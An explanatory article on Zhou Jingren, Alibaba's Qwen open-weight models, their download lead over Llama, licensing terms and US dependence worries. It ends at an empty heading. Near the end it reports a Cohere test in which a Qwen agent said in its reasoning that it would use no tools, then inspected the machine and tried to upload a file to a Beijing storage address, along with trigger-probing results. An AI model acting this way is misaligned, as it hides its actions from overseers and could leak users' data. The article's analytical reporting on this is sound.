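# Zhou Jingren, Qwen and the US–China contest over open-weight AI models

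## Zhou Jingren and Alibaba's reasons for releasing Qwen, 2022–2025

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Most of the models are free for anyone to download, and in 2025 Qwen passed Llama, from the American company Meta, as the most downloaded family of such models. The computer scientist Zhou Jingren led Qwen's development, and for most of that time he was also chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, the division that rents out the company's computers. His two jobs largely explain why Alibaba gave the models away.

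### What Alibaba releases

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Many companies keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests to the company's servers and usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The company can raise the price, withdraw the model or refuse a customer. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, keep their data in-house, and go on using that version whatever the developer does next.

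Open source in the strict sense also requires enough code and information about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it. Alibaba uses the term for open weights alone, and sometimes overstates what they allow. *Alibaba's Open-Source AI Journey* (2025), an article on the company's news site, Alizila, lists researchers' ability to inspect training data among the benefits of openness. But the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives Alibaba 0 for explaining how it acquires that data. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 does give the quantity (36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects) and the broad kinds of material.

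Much of the value of open weights comes from adapting them. A developer who wants a model for legal work can further train a general base model on legal documents, at a small fraction of the cost of starting from nothing. Whether the developer may sell this derivative depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, allows free commercial use and modification. Alibaba's earliest terms were more restrictive. China Daily (2023) reported that companies with 100 million or more monthly users had to request a licence. In 2024, according to *More, Better Open Source Options*, many Qwen2.5 models carried Apache 2.0, but the versions with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters still required special arrangements for commercial use.

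### Zhou's career and the releases up to Qwen3

Zhou came to language models from databases and distributed systems, in which thousands of computers work together as one. After a doctorate at Columbia University he spent 11 years at Microsoft, where, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Jingren (周靖人)* (2026), he worked on a distributed data system called SCOPE and on the infrastructure of the Bing search engine. He moved to Alibaba in July 2016 according to Fudan University's *Vice President of Ali Cloud*, or in 2015 according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of a long interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost. His work there included running search and recommendation for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In late 2022 he became chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of the Tongyi Lab, which builds Qwen. In October 2025 he joined the Alibaba Partnership,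 the small group of executives that steers the company, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026). In his biographical note in *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), Zhou, by then chief scientist, describes himself as Qwen's founder and leader.

Alibaba's open releases began before Qwen existed. On 3 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Alibaba (2022) announced ModelScope, a site for sharing models that included hundreds of its own. Alibaba launched the first Qwen model, under its Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023 as a service on its own servers. In August 2023 the company published the weights of two small versions with 7 billion parameters each, and in December it added one ten times that size. On 19 September 2024 Alibaba Cloud (2024) released more than 100 Qwen2.5 models,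 including specialised ones for code and mathematics.

Qwen3 came out on 29 April 2025 in eight open sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Its main new feature was a switch between quick answers and slower step-by-step reasoning, and developers could limit the amount of reasoning. The largest version uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 22 billion parameters are active at a time, so it is much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

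### Zhou's case for openness

Zhou's most consistent argument is about cost. LongPort's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) reported his remarks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024, where he said that training and updating large models was so expensive that the vast majority of AI developers and small and medium-sized firms could not afford to build their own. In the LatePost interview, published on the day of the Qwen3 release, he said that a free model lets a company try AI in its business without hesitation. He also explained that the 4-billion-parameter size was for phones, the 8-billion size for personal computers and cars, and the 32-billion size for large-scale commercial use.

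This part of the case is sound. A firm that starts from Qwen avoids nearly all the cost of training, and a developer interested only in prestige would be unlikely to make a model small enough for a phone. But the firm still has to pay for computing power to run the model, and Alibaba sells that computing power.

Zhou also argues that openness improves the technology. When Alibaba Cloud released the first open Qwen models in August 2023, he hoped the approach would bring in "collective wisdom". In a May 2024 interview carried by LongPort (2024), he said he wanted everyone to explore the uses of the models in parallel. In the later LatePost interview, he argued that models were becoming a basic input to production, so releasing them free would spread them fastest and speed up the whole industry. Outside developers would also contribute ideas, and companies would report what worked. He said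 that staying closed "carries greater risk" because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. His examples were the Android phone operating system and Spark, a tool for processing large data sets.

The interviewer asked Zhou about a remark by his former Microsoft colleague Harry Shum, that whoever is in first place stays closed and whoever is second opens up. Zhou replied by citing successful open software, which does not really address Shum's point. A company behind the leaders has less to lose by giving its work away and more to gain from wide use, and that can be true even if open technology eventually wins.

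The comparison with software is also loose because programmers' improvements to Spark can go into its next version, whereas a company that retrains Qwen ends up with a separate model. Alibaba learns from that model only if the company publishes its methods or gets in touch. Some of this does happen. Lin Junyang, who was in charge of Qwen's open releases, wrote in April 2024 that the community had given the team a lot of feedback, according to Cao's article *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. It is hard to tell from outside how much that feedback improved Qwen.

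### How free weights earn money

Serving a downloaded model to thousands of customers takes specialised chips, storage, and engineers to keep the service running at busy hours, and most companies would rather rent all this than buy it. Zhang Liang, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, described what the company offers in a television discussion that Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* transcribes. Customers with strong technical teams rent computing power and install open models on it themselves. Those who prefer an API use the Bailian platform, called Model Studio in English, and customers with no technical staff buy finished products. An engineer who already knows Qwen from the free version is a likely buyer at any of these levels.

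Zhou tends to present this as an engineering matter. He told LatePost that the cloud and the models had equal priority because they were inseparable. A weak model would devalue the cloud's AI services, he said, and a weak cloud would make even a strong model expensive to use. In September 2025, he said at Apsara, Alibaba's annual technology conference, that competition was now "about systems versus systems" (KrASIA, *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025*, 2025). When LatePost asked what worries senior managers had raised about losing sales of closed models, he said there had been no heated discussions.

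Zhou's colleagues have been more direct about the commercial motive. In August 2023 Daniel Zhang, then Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that the best way to profit from AI was to have all AI companies and models running on Alibaba's infrastructure (Li, 2023, *Alibaba Cloud Vows to Bet on AI Revolution*). Lin wrote in his 2024 post that the developers using Qwen were mainly core engineers at potential customers. Joe Tsai, the chairman, said in early 2026 that Alibaba was making money from its open models because people trained and ran their own models on its cloud (Alibaba, 2026, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*).

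Alibaba's cloud revenue has grown, but the reported figures don't isolate the effect of the open releases. Alibaba (2025) reported a rise of 26% in the year to the June quarter of 2025, with AI products bringing in over a fifth of revenue from outside customers, and growth reached 34% in the following quarter. These figures combine closed Qwen models, other developers' models and customers who came for the open weights, so they cannot establish the conclusion in KrASIA's article that the open releases had already turned into revenue. Zhou's own numbers from July 2024 don't isolate the effect either. Bailian's customers had risen from 90,000 to 230,000 in two months, but Alibaba had cut its prices in May, by 97% for one leading model, and Zhou himself linked the new customers to the cut.

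More direct evidence comes from *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙”* (李, 2025), which reported from the 2025 Apsara conference that many companies were installing open Qwen models on Alibaba Cloud themselves, while others paid for API access. The article does not give the number of companies installing the models themselves.

The plan also has a weakness, because a permissive licence lets users run Qwen on machines that Alibaba doesn't own. Alibaba is still well placed to win their business in China, where the research firm Omdia put its share of the AI cloud market at 35.8% in the first half of 2025, more than the next three providers combined. But an American start-up that adopts Qwen is more likely to rent from an American provider, in which case Alibaba earns nothing directly. Baidu also has a cloud business, but in 2024 its head, Robin Li, refused to open its Ernie model on the ground that doing so was not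 cost-effective.

At least for small firms, Alibaba's commercial motive is largely consistent with Zhou's talk of AI for everyone, because Alibaba gains when more of them use Qwen and they gain from not paying for it. The two conflict over the strongest models. In the May 2024 interview, Zhou spoke of opening "the most advanced technology", but Alibaba Cloud kept its flagship, Qwen-Max, proprietary at the September event where he announced more than 100 open models. It also kept Qwen3-Max proprietary a year later, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* notes, and did not announce an open Max model until August 2026.

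Zhou called ModelScope open, neutral and non-profit in an interview with the Chinese news site 环球网 (2025), and it does carry models from rivals such as ByteDance and Tencent. But a cloud company can profit while staying neutral about models, because it charges for computing whichever model the customer picks.

### A global foundation, and what Zhou leaves out

Zhou made the most sweeping version of the argument in the discussion with Zhang Liang that the state broadcaster CCTV aired on 25 January 2026. The programme described its theme as why Chinese models were becoming a global AI foundation. The guests from other companies were all Alibaba customers, so nobody was there to challenge him. Zhou warned that the cost of computing could leave the best technology with a handful of large companies, and said that something as important as AI "shouldn't be owned by only a few players". He compared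 Alibaba Cloud's role to supplying water, electricity and fuel.

In the same answer he said that Chinese models were gaining the potential to help shape technical standards instead of just following them, and that the open-source community would help China find its own technological path. He did not address the tension between these aims. Open weights spread the use of AI widely, but whoever supplies the underlying model still decides what goes into the next version, and on what terms. The most ambitious slogan, that Qwen should become the "operating system of the AI era", came from Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive since 2023.

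Zhou has said very little on record about the safety of open weights. The usual worry is that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and that anyone who has them can train away a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. None of the statements above deals with this. Alibaba vice-president Qian Lei, rather than Zhou, presented the company's approach to AI safety at a seminar in December 2024, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024).

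Zhou has also said little about the United States. In GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud Chief Technology Officer Zhou Jingren* (2025), he attributes the rapid pace of releases to companies "keeping up with each other" in a global race, and he told LatePost that the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google were worth learning from. Lin made the franker remarks that reached the foreign press in January 2026, about American chip controls and the poor odds of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs, as Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) shows. Zhou had spoken at Columbia in New York two months earlier. According to the account in Young's *What We Miss When We Talk About AI* (2025), he discussed the engineering needed to train models and serve them to millions of people, but not safety or rivalry.

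## How Qwen overtook Llama and who built on it, 2024–2026

Zhou argued that giving models away would spread them fastest, and Qwen did spread quickly. In August 2024, 44% of newly uploaded derivatives were based on Meta's Llama, its highest share ever. By February 2026, Llama's share was 11% and Qwen's was 69%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the most careful public count of this change.

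### How Lambert and Brand counted

They tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, from November 2023 to March 2026. They counted any request for a model's files as a download, whether it came from a person or a script. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the early part of the period, and from July 2025 they recorded the totals themselves daily. They removed abnormal spikes from the earlier figures but not the later ones. They also left out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers so search systems can compare passages.

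They identified derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They counted a derivative only if it had more than five downloads and its parent was on their list. They excluded copies that merely repackage a model to run on a personal computer.

By this method, Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million cumulative downloads against 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion downloads, about four-fifths of them Qwen's, and American models had 723 million.

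Qwen's share of new derivatives was 1% in January 2024. Lambert and Brand date its lead to "as early as June 2024", though they also write that the spike that month was mostly spam and that Llama led in the second half of the year. The 69% share was a high point, reached in the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. From May 2025 onward, Qwen's share was usually 40% or more, far ahead of Llama and Google's Gemma at roughly 10% each.

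Lambert runs the ATOM Project, a campaign for more American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps his case. But anyone can check the list of models and the current download counts, and a separate team, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), found the same order. They counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models and more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Their one-year figure for those two Llama generations is higher than Lambert and Brand's figure for every Llama model since 2023. So the ranking looks solid, but the totals depend heavily on who is counting and how they clean the data.

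### Why Qwen pulled ahead

Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from its small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of the downloads in that range. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese companies combined.

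Download totals somewhat exaggerate the popularity of small models. Programmers often set up automatic tests that fetch a small model every time they change their code, and each fetch counts as a download. There are also more small models, which raises their combined total. Hugging Face (2026) found that the typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical top-ten model with more than 100 billion. Still, a student with one graphics card or a company with a tight budget needs a small model, and Alibaba offered several in every generation.

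Licences also helped. Meta's licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Alibaba's first terms were stricter, but it later released most of Qwen2.5 and all the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which has no such threshold. Permissive licences are now common among Chinese developers. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Licences can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's earlier success to the same two things, permissive terms and a range of sizes.

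Meta then stopped supplying the range of sizes. In April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, it released Llama 4 in two versions with 109 billion and 400 billion total parameters, both too large for an ordinary laptop. A developer with a small Llama 3 model had no obvious newer Llama to move to, whereas Qwen3 started at 0.6 billion parameters. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so missing a generation is damaging. Meta also annoyed developers by entering a specially tuned version of Llama 4, different from the one it released, in a popular chatbot ranking.

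On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many hosted models, Llama's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied data only on the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model was among them. Older Llama models remain popular on Hugging Face. In May 2026 the most downloaded model of 7 to 9 billion parameters was still Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was nearly two years old. It had 152.4 million downloads, compared with 133.8 million for the closest Qwen model.

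### DeepSeek's different role

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 reasoning model caused a sensation in January 2025, had 128.2 million downloads by January 2026, far fewer than Qwen. It is strongest in very large models, with 47% of downloads among those above 250 billion parameters. This is the only size class in which Lambert and Brand found no significant lead for Qwen.

Few people can run such a model themselves, so most use a hosting service, where DeepSeek was well ahead. Its V3 and R1 models processed up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025. By January 2026 their share had fallen to 31.1%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released the month before. Token share can evidently shift much faster than cumulative downloads. Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That holds for the rise of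 Chinese models as a group, but OpenRouter's figures put DeepSeek first, though the top-ten cut-off undercounts a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over dozens of models.

The DeepSeek and Qwen families also overlap. When DeepSeek released R1, it used R1's answers to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, a technique called distillation. By May 2026, the 32-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen, had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1 itself, which had 24.8 million. Many people who thought they were trying DeepSeek on their own machines were using a retrained Qwen model.

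### Three billion downloads

The August 2026 figures show how easily these counts mislead. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads "in the past six months" and had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face had just published counts of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared the two sets of figures and concluded that Qwen's lead was smaller than Alibaba said.

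Alibaba's download figure is 955 million, or 47%, higher than Hugging Face's. TNW mistakenly describes it as "about a third larger", when Hugging Face's figure is about a third smaller than Alibaba's. Alibaba's count of derivative models is almost exactly double Hugging Face's.

Alibaba's and Hugging Face's download counts differ mostly because they cover different periods. Alibaba (2026) wrote in its quarterly results on 20 August that the models had passed 3 billion downloads "to date", meaning all time. Hugging Face's 2,045 million covers only January to July 2026, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Alibaba Cloud had reported one billion downloads on Hugging Face by 21 January. Adding that to Hugging Face's figure gives 3,045 million, but this counts three weeks of January twice and omits the first half of August. Correcting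 for both at the year's average of about 290 million a month brings the total to just under 3 billion.

So the two sources roughly agree, and the "six months" was a mistake. Hugging Face alone accounts for nearly all of the 3 billion, which casts some doubt on CCPIT's explanation that Alibaba's figure is higher because it includes other sites such as ModelScope. Qwen also led by a wide margin. For the same seven months, Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

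Hugging Face counted over 2 billion downloads in seven months, while Lambert and Brand counted 942.1 million in more than two years. Growth explains part of the gap, since their total stops in March and by 23 May the 27 Qwen models in their lists of the most downloaded had about 1,317 million on their own. They also count only language models, whereas Alibaba publishes Qwen models for other purposes too. Finally, they removed spikes from the data before July 2025, which may matter a good deal. They give 2.04 billion downloads for all their tracked models, but elsewhere write that the same models had over 3 billion, and don't explain the difference.

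Alibaba's own figures can also be hard to reconcile. eHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) appeared on 13 January, eight days before Alibaba put the total at one billion. Lambert and Brand counted 87.5 million Qwen downloads in all of December, so the two totals must come from different counts or different dates.

The gap in derivatives probably comes from different definitions. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 models when it included everything tagged Qwen. Alibaba Cloud had already claimed more than 180,000 by October 2025, which fits only the wider count. Hugging Face's narrower figure has kept growing. Constellation Research quotes its August report as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) puts the total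 above 170,000 by the autumn. Even the narrower count doesn't measure the number of products, since anyone can upload a derivative. The August report found that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

### Companies

In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Evidence about particular companies' use of open models is even scarcer, because a firm that runs a model on its own servers has no reason to announce it.

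Airbnb is the best-known exception. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the company was relying heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, and called the model very good, fast and cheap. He said Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but not much in production, because there were faster and cheaper ones. The agent combined 13 models from several developers. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States.

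Airbnb could afford any model on the market, and it uses Qwen for a demanding commercial task. This use adds almost nothing to Qwen's download figures, because Airbnb needs to download the files only once to serve all its customers. It also brings Alibaba no obvious cloud revenue, because the servers are American.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told The Economist in 2025 that if a start-up pitching to his firm was using open models, there was about an 80% chance that they were Chinese. He later explained that only 20% to 30% of the start-ups used open models, which means that 16% to 24% used Chinese ones. The most quoted figure for start-ups, that 80% of them use Chinese models, misstates his claim. His estimates are based on his impression of the companies that pitched to his firm, not on a survey.

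There are also individual cases, but not all of them involve Qwen. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes large Chinese models as crucial for many American start-ups that want to train their own specialised models. Its example is Composer, which the coding company Cursor made from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Qwen is weakest in large models, so a start-up that relies on Chinese models may be relying on one of Alibaba's competitors. Hosting companies' figures don't resolve this. Fireworks, an American host, announced in autumn 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had adapted, but the announcement, as Lambert reports it, doesn't break that total down by original developer.

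### Researchers and the spurious-rewards result

Academic researchers came to rely on Qwen for a different reason. After DeepSeek released R1, many wanted to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It works best on subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

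Qwen suited these experiments well. Alibaba published base models that it had not yet trained to chat, in sizes a university could afford to retrain. It also published Qwen2.5-Math versions trained on a great deal of mathematics. Scores on these models also rose quickly, which made the results encouraging. Once enough papers had used Qwen, new ones used it too so their results would be comparable.

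In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues, including Lambert, tested whether the quick gains came from the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with the same method, changing only the rule for giving the reward, and tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| The model earned a reward for | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
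| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer it gave most often itself | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting its answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, though they carry no information about mathematics. The same spurious rewards mostly failed to improve Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

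The researchers argue that the training brought out something Qwen could already do. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing a short program and predicting its output, without being able to run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards, and these answers were right more often than its others. Random rewards could have this effect because the training algorithm uses clipping, which limits how far each step can change the model. In practice the limit favours whatever the model already does often. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

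Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, Qwen's rate fell to zero. They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and on these only correct rewards improved Qwen's performance. Both explanations may be partly true, since a model can have a useful habit and also have memorised the questions.

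A paper that tests a new training method only on Qwen2.5 and reports a gain of 20 points hasn't shown much, because random rewards can produce the same gain. Correct rewards still did best, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning fails. But a convincing study needs a comparison with random rewards, a second family of models and problems newer than the models. OLMo is a useful second family because the Allen Institute publishes its training data, which researchers can search for the test questions. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour what it was trained on.

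## Dependence on Qwen and Alibaba's tighter terms in 2026

By 2026, Airbnb's customer-service agent, many academic experiments and a large share of new derivatives on Hugging Face relied on Qwen. American critics call this dependence, a word that covers three worries: that Alibaba might change its terms or stop releasing models, that a model might behave in ways its user cannot detect, and that Chinese developers might gain lasting influence over the software others build on their models. Addressing one worry may not address the others. For example, running Qwen on American servers protects data but does not affect the terms of Alibaba's next licence.

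### The closed flagships

Alibaba calls its strongest models Max, and in 2026 it kept most of them closed. On 20 April it released a preview of Qwen3.6-Max that customers could use only through its own services, according to The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet*. Alibaba did publish the weights of two smaller Qwen3.6 models. Qwen3.7-Max was closed too. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top models private since late 2025.

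In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and was the first Max model that anyone could download. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November with closed weights. All the Max models before Qwen3.8-Max were also closed, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed release as a break with earlier flagships.

The launch post for Qwen4-Max promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba soon released one of these under Apache 2.0, as TechNode reported on 4 December in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time.

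Alibaba is more likely to have kept Qwen4-Max closed for revenue than because the model leads the field, since anyone who wants to use it has to pay Alibaba. Harry Shum has remarked that the leader stays closed and the runner-up opens, but on Alibaba's own charts Qwen4-Max came first in only 4 of 16 tests, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI or China's Moonshot AI led the other 12. The price is low for now, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and the input price is 25% below that of Qwen3.8-Max. But customers who build on Qwen4-Max can't run their own copy if the price goes up.

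### The licence for Qwen3.8-Max

Even the open release in August came with conditions. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes a custom licence similar to the permissive MIT licence, with two additions. Anyone whose use of the model reaches more than 100 million monthly active users or brings in more than $20 million a month must credit it. A company that sells access to the model, or sells a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once revenue passes $50 million a year. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the $50 million threshold applies to any 12 consecutive months.

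The $50 million threshold is much the stricter of the two for the services it covers. It works out at about $4.2 million a month, so a coding assistant earning $5 million a month would need Alibaba's permission, even though its revenue would be well below the level at which it must credit Qwen. eWeek and DeepLearning.AI differ on some details. eWeek refers to an "AI work assistant", a broader category than a coding assistant, and seems to count all of a business's revenue, whereas DeepLearning.AI counts the revenue of the service. If total revenue counts, a large company would need permission for even a small new service.

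Alibaba's 2023 terms were stricter in one respect, because they required any company with 100 million monthly users to request a licence. Under the 2026 terms, a company of that size only has to give credit, unless it is in one of the businesses Alibaba singled out. Those businesses matter because they can earn money from Qwen without paying Alibaba, which was the weak point in Alibaba's original plan.

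Qwen3.8-Max is so large that most people who want to use it will need a hosting service, and a large host will need an agreement with Alibaba. The programmer Simon Willison gives the size of an open Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters as 807 gigabytes. At the same precision, Qwen3.8-Max would take up nearly 5 terabytes. Alibaba also left features out of the download, which handles only text and lacks the one-million-token context window, which sets how much material the model can take in at once.

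Alibaba set no such limits on Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for consumer hardware. Its weights include all its features and carry the standard Apache 2.0 licence. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, like the flagship, has special terms. Alibaba published it on 24 August as a preview of its next design, under a separate Qwen Community License.

### Zhou's changing role

Lin Junyang, who ran Qwen's open releases, left in March 2026. Several other contributors resigned around the same time, and Willison relayed a report that many young researchers had left on a single day. Alibaba's chief executive attended an emergency staff meeting. Zhou took over Qwen, then became chief scientist in June. In September, Alibaba named Liu Dayiheng head of Qwen. Alibaba opened its first Max model before Liu's appointment and closed the next one after it, but the timing doesn't show who made either decision.

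Alibaba's closed flagship models are hard to reconcile with Zhou's earlier statements. In 2025 he argued that staying closed was the riskier choice because open technology catches up, and in January 2026 he warned against leaving AI to a few companies. His argument about cost holds up better, since a small firm can still use Qwen4-35B-A3B for free, adapt it and sell the result. In 2024 he also spoke of opening Alibaba's most advanced technology, but the company has mostly not done so.

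### If Alibaba stopped releasing models

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer ones. The copyright permission in the Apache 2.0 license is also irrevocable. Airbnb's agent would therefore still work if Alibaba stopped publishing weights.

The loss would come gradually, as the old model fell behind newer ones. A company that summarises support calls might not notice for a year or two, but researchers who want to compare their methods on current models would notice within months. They could switch to another developer's open models, though they would have to redo some work. Customers of Qwen4-Max are more exposed because Alibaba could cut off their access overnight.

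The Chinese government could also intervene. In the foreword to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee, the chairmen say that Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. This evidence is thin, and it is in tension with the foreword's claim that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A restriction could cut off foreign customers of hosted models or stop future open releases, but it could not remove files that people had already downloaded.

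### Whether a downloaded Qwen can leak data

A company can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so it has to look for security problems by running the model and watching what it does. The House committees accept that keeping the model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, IANS reports. But in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published a test suggesting that this isn't enough protection when the model can run commands.

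Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a routine security exercise. The model was working as an agent, so it could run commands on the test machine. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then inspected the machine and tried to send a file to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The transfer failed because Cohere had cut the machine off from the internet, and the file held only a short piece of test text.

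According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Cohere estimated that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same task again. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week might still see up to 100 such calls.

To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it write the rest, hundreds of times. At one step, a small addition to the command raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%, and the share pointing to an address on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. These figures are weak evidence of how often Qwen does this unprompted, because a partly written network command already steers the model towards the network. Cohere replied that the original attempt had involved no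 such help.

KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) collects critics' other objections. Cohere had published the record of only one spontaneous attempt, and that record stops before the result. Some of the addresses the model produced in the later tests were at Amazon and Microsoft. The news site VentureBeat found nothing when it looked for the Beijing storage location, though the location may have existed during the test. Most importantly, nobody had run the same test on Llama, DeepSeek or OpenAI's open model, so it can't show that Qwen is worse than other models. Alibaba had not replied to enquiries from VentureBeat and The Register by 27 October.

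Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. The second is more plausible. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments on its own cloud, saving files to Alibaba storage would have been normal there, and the model may occasionally do the same elsewhere. Someone planting a backdoor would have little reason to make it send placeholder text. One initial sceptic went through the records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but none of a backdoor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that the company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells models to governments that might otherwise use free Chinese ones.

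Whichever explanation is right, a company running Qwen as an agent should block every network connection the task doesn't require, and check what the agent does instead of relying on the plans in its reasoning. A company doesn't face this particular risk if it uses Qwen only to produce text and the model can't run commands or reach the network.

The House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) does not name Qwen when describing this finding, so the finding shouldn't count as evidence against Qwen. The report's most serious warning about cyberattacks concerns a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu. Its general point that people can cheaply remove safeguards applies to open-weight models from any country.

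Alibaba has paid some attention to these risks. Stan reports that Alibaba removed material meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data, kept material on defence, and added training to reduce the risk of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Alibaba announced these steps for a closed model, whose use it can monitor and cut off.

### The distillation accusation

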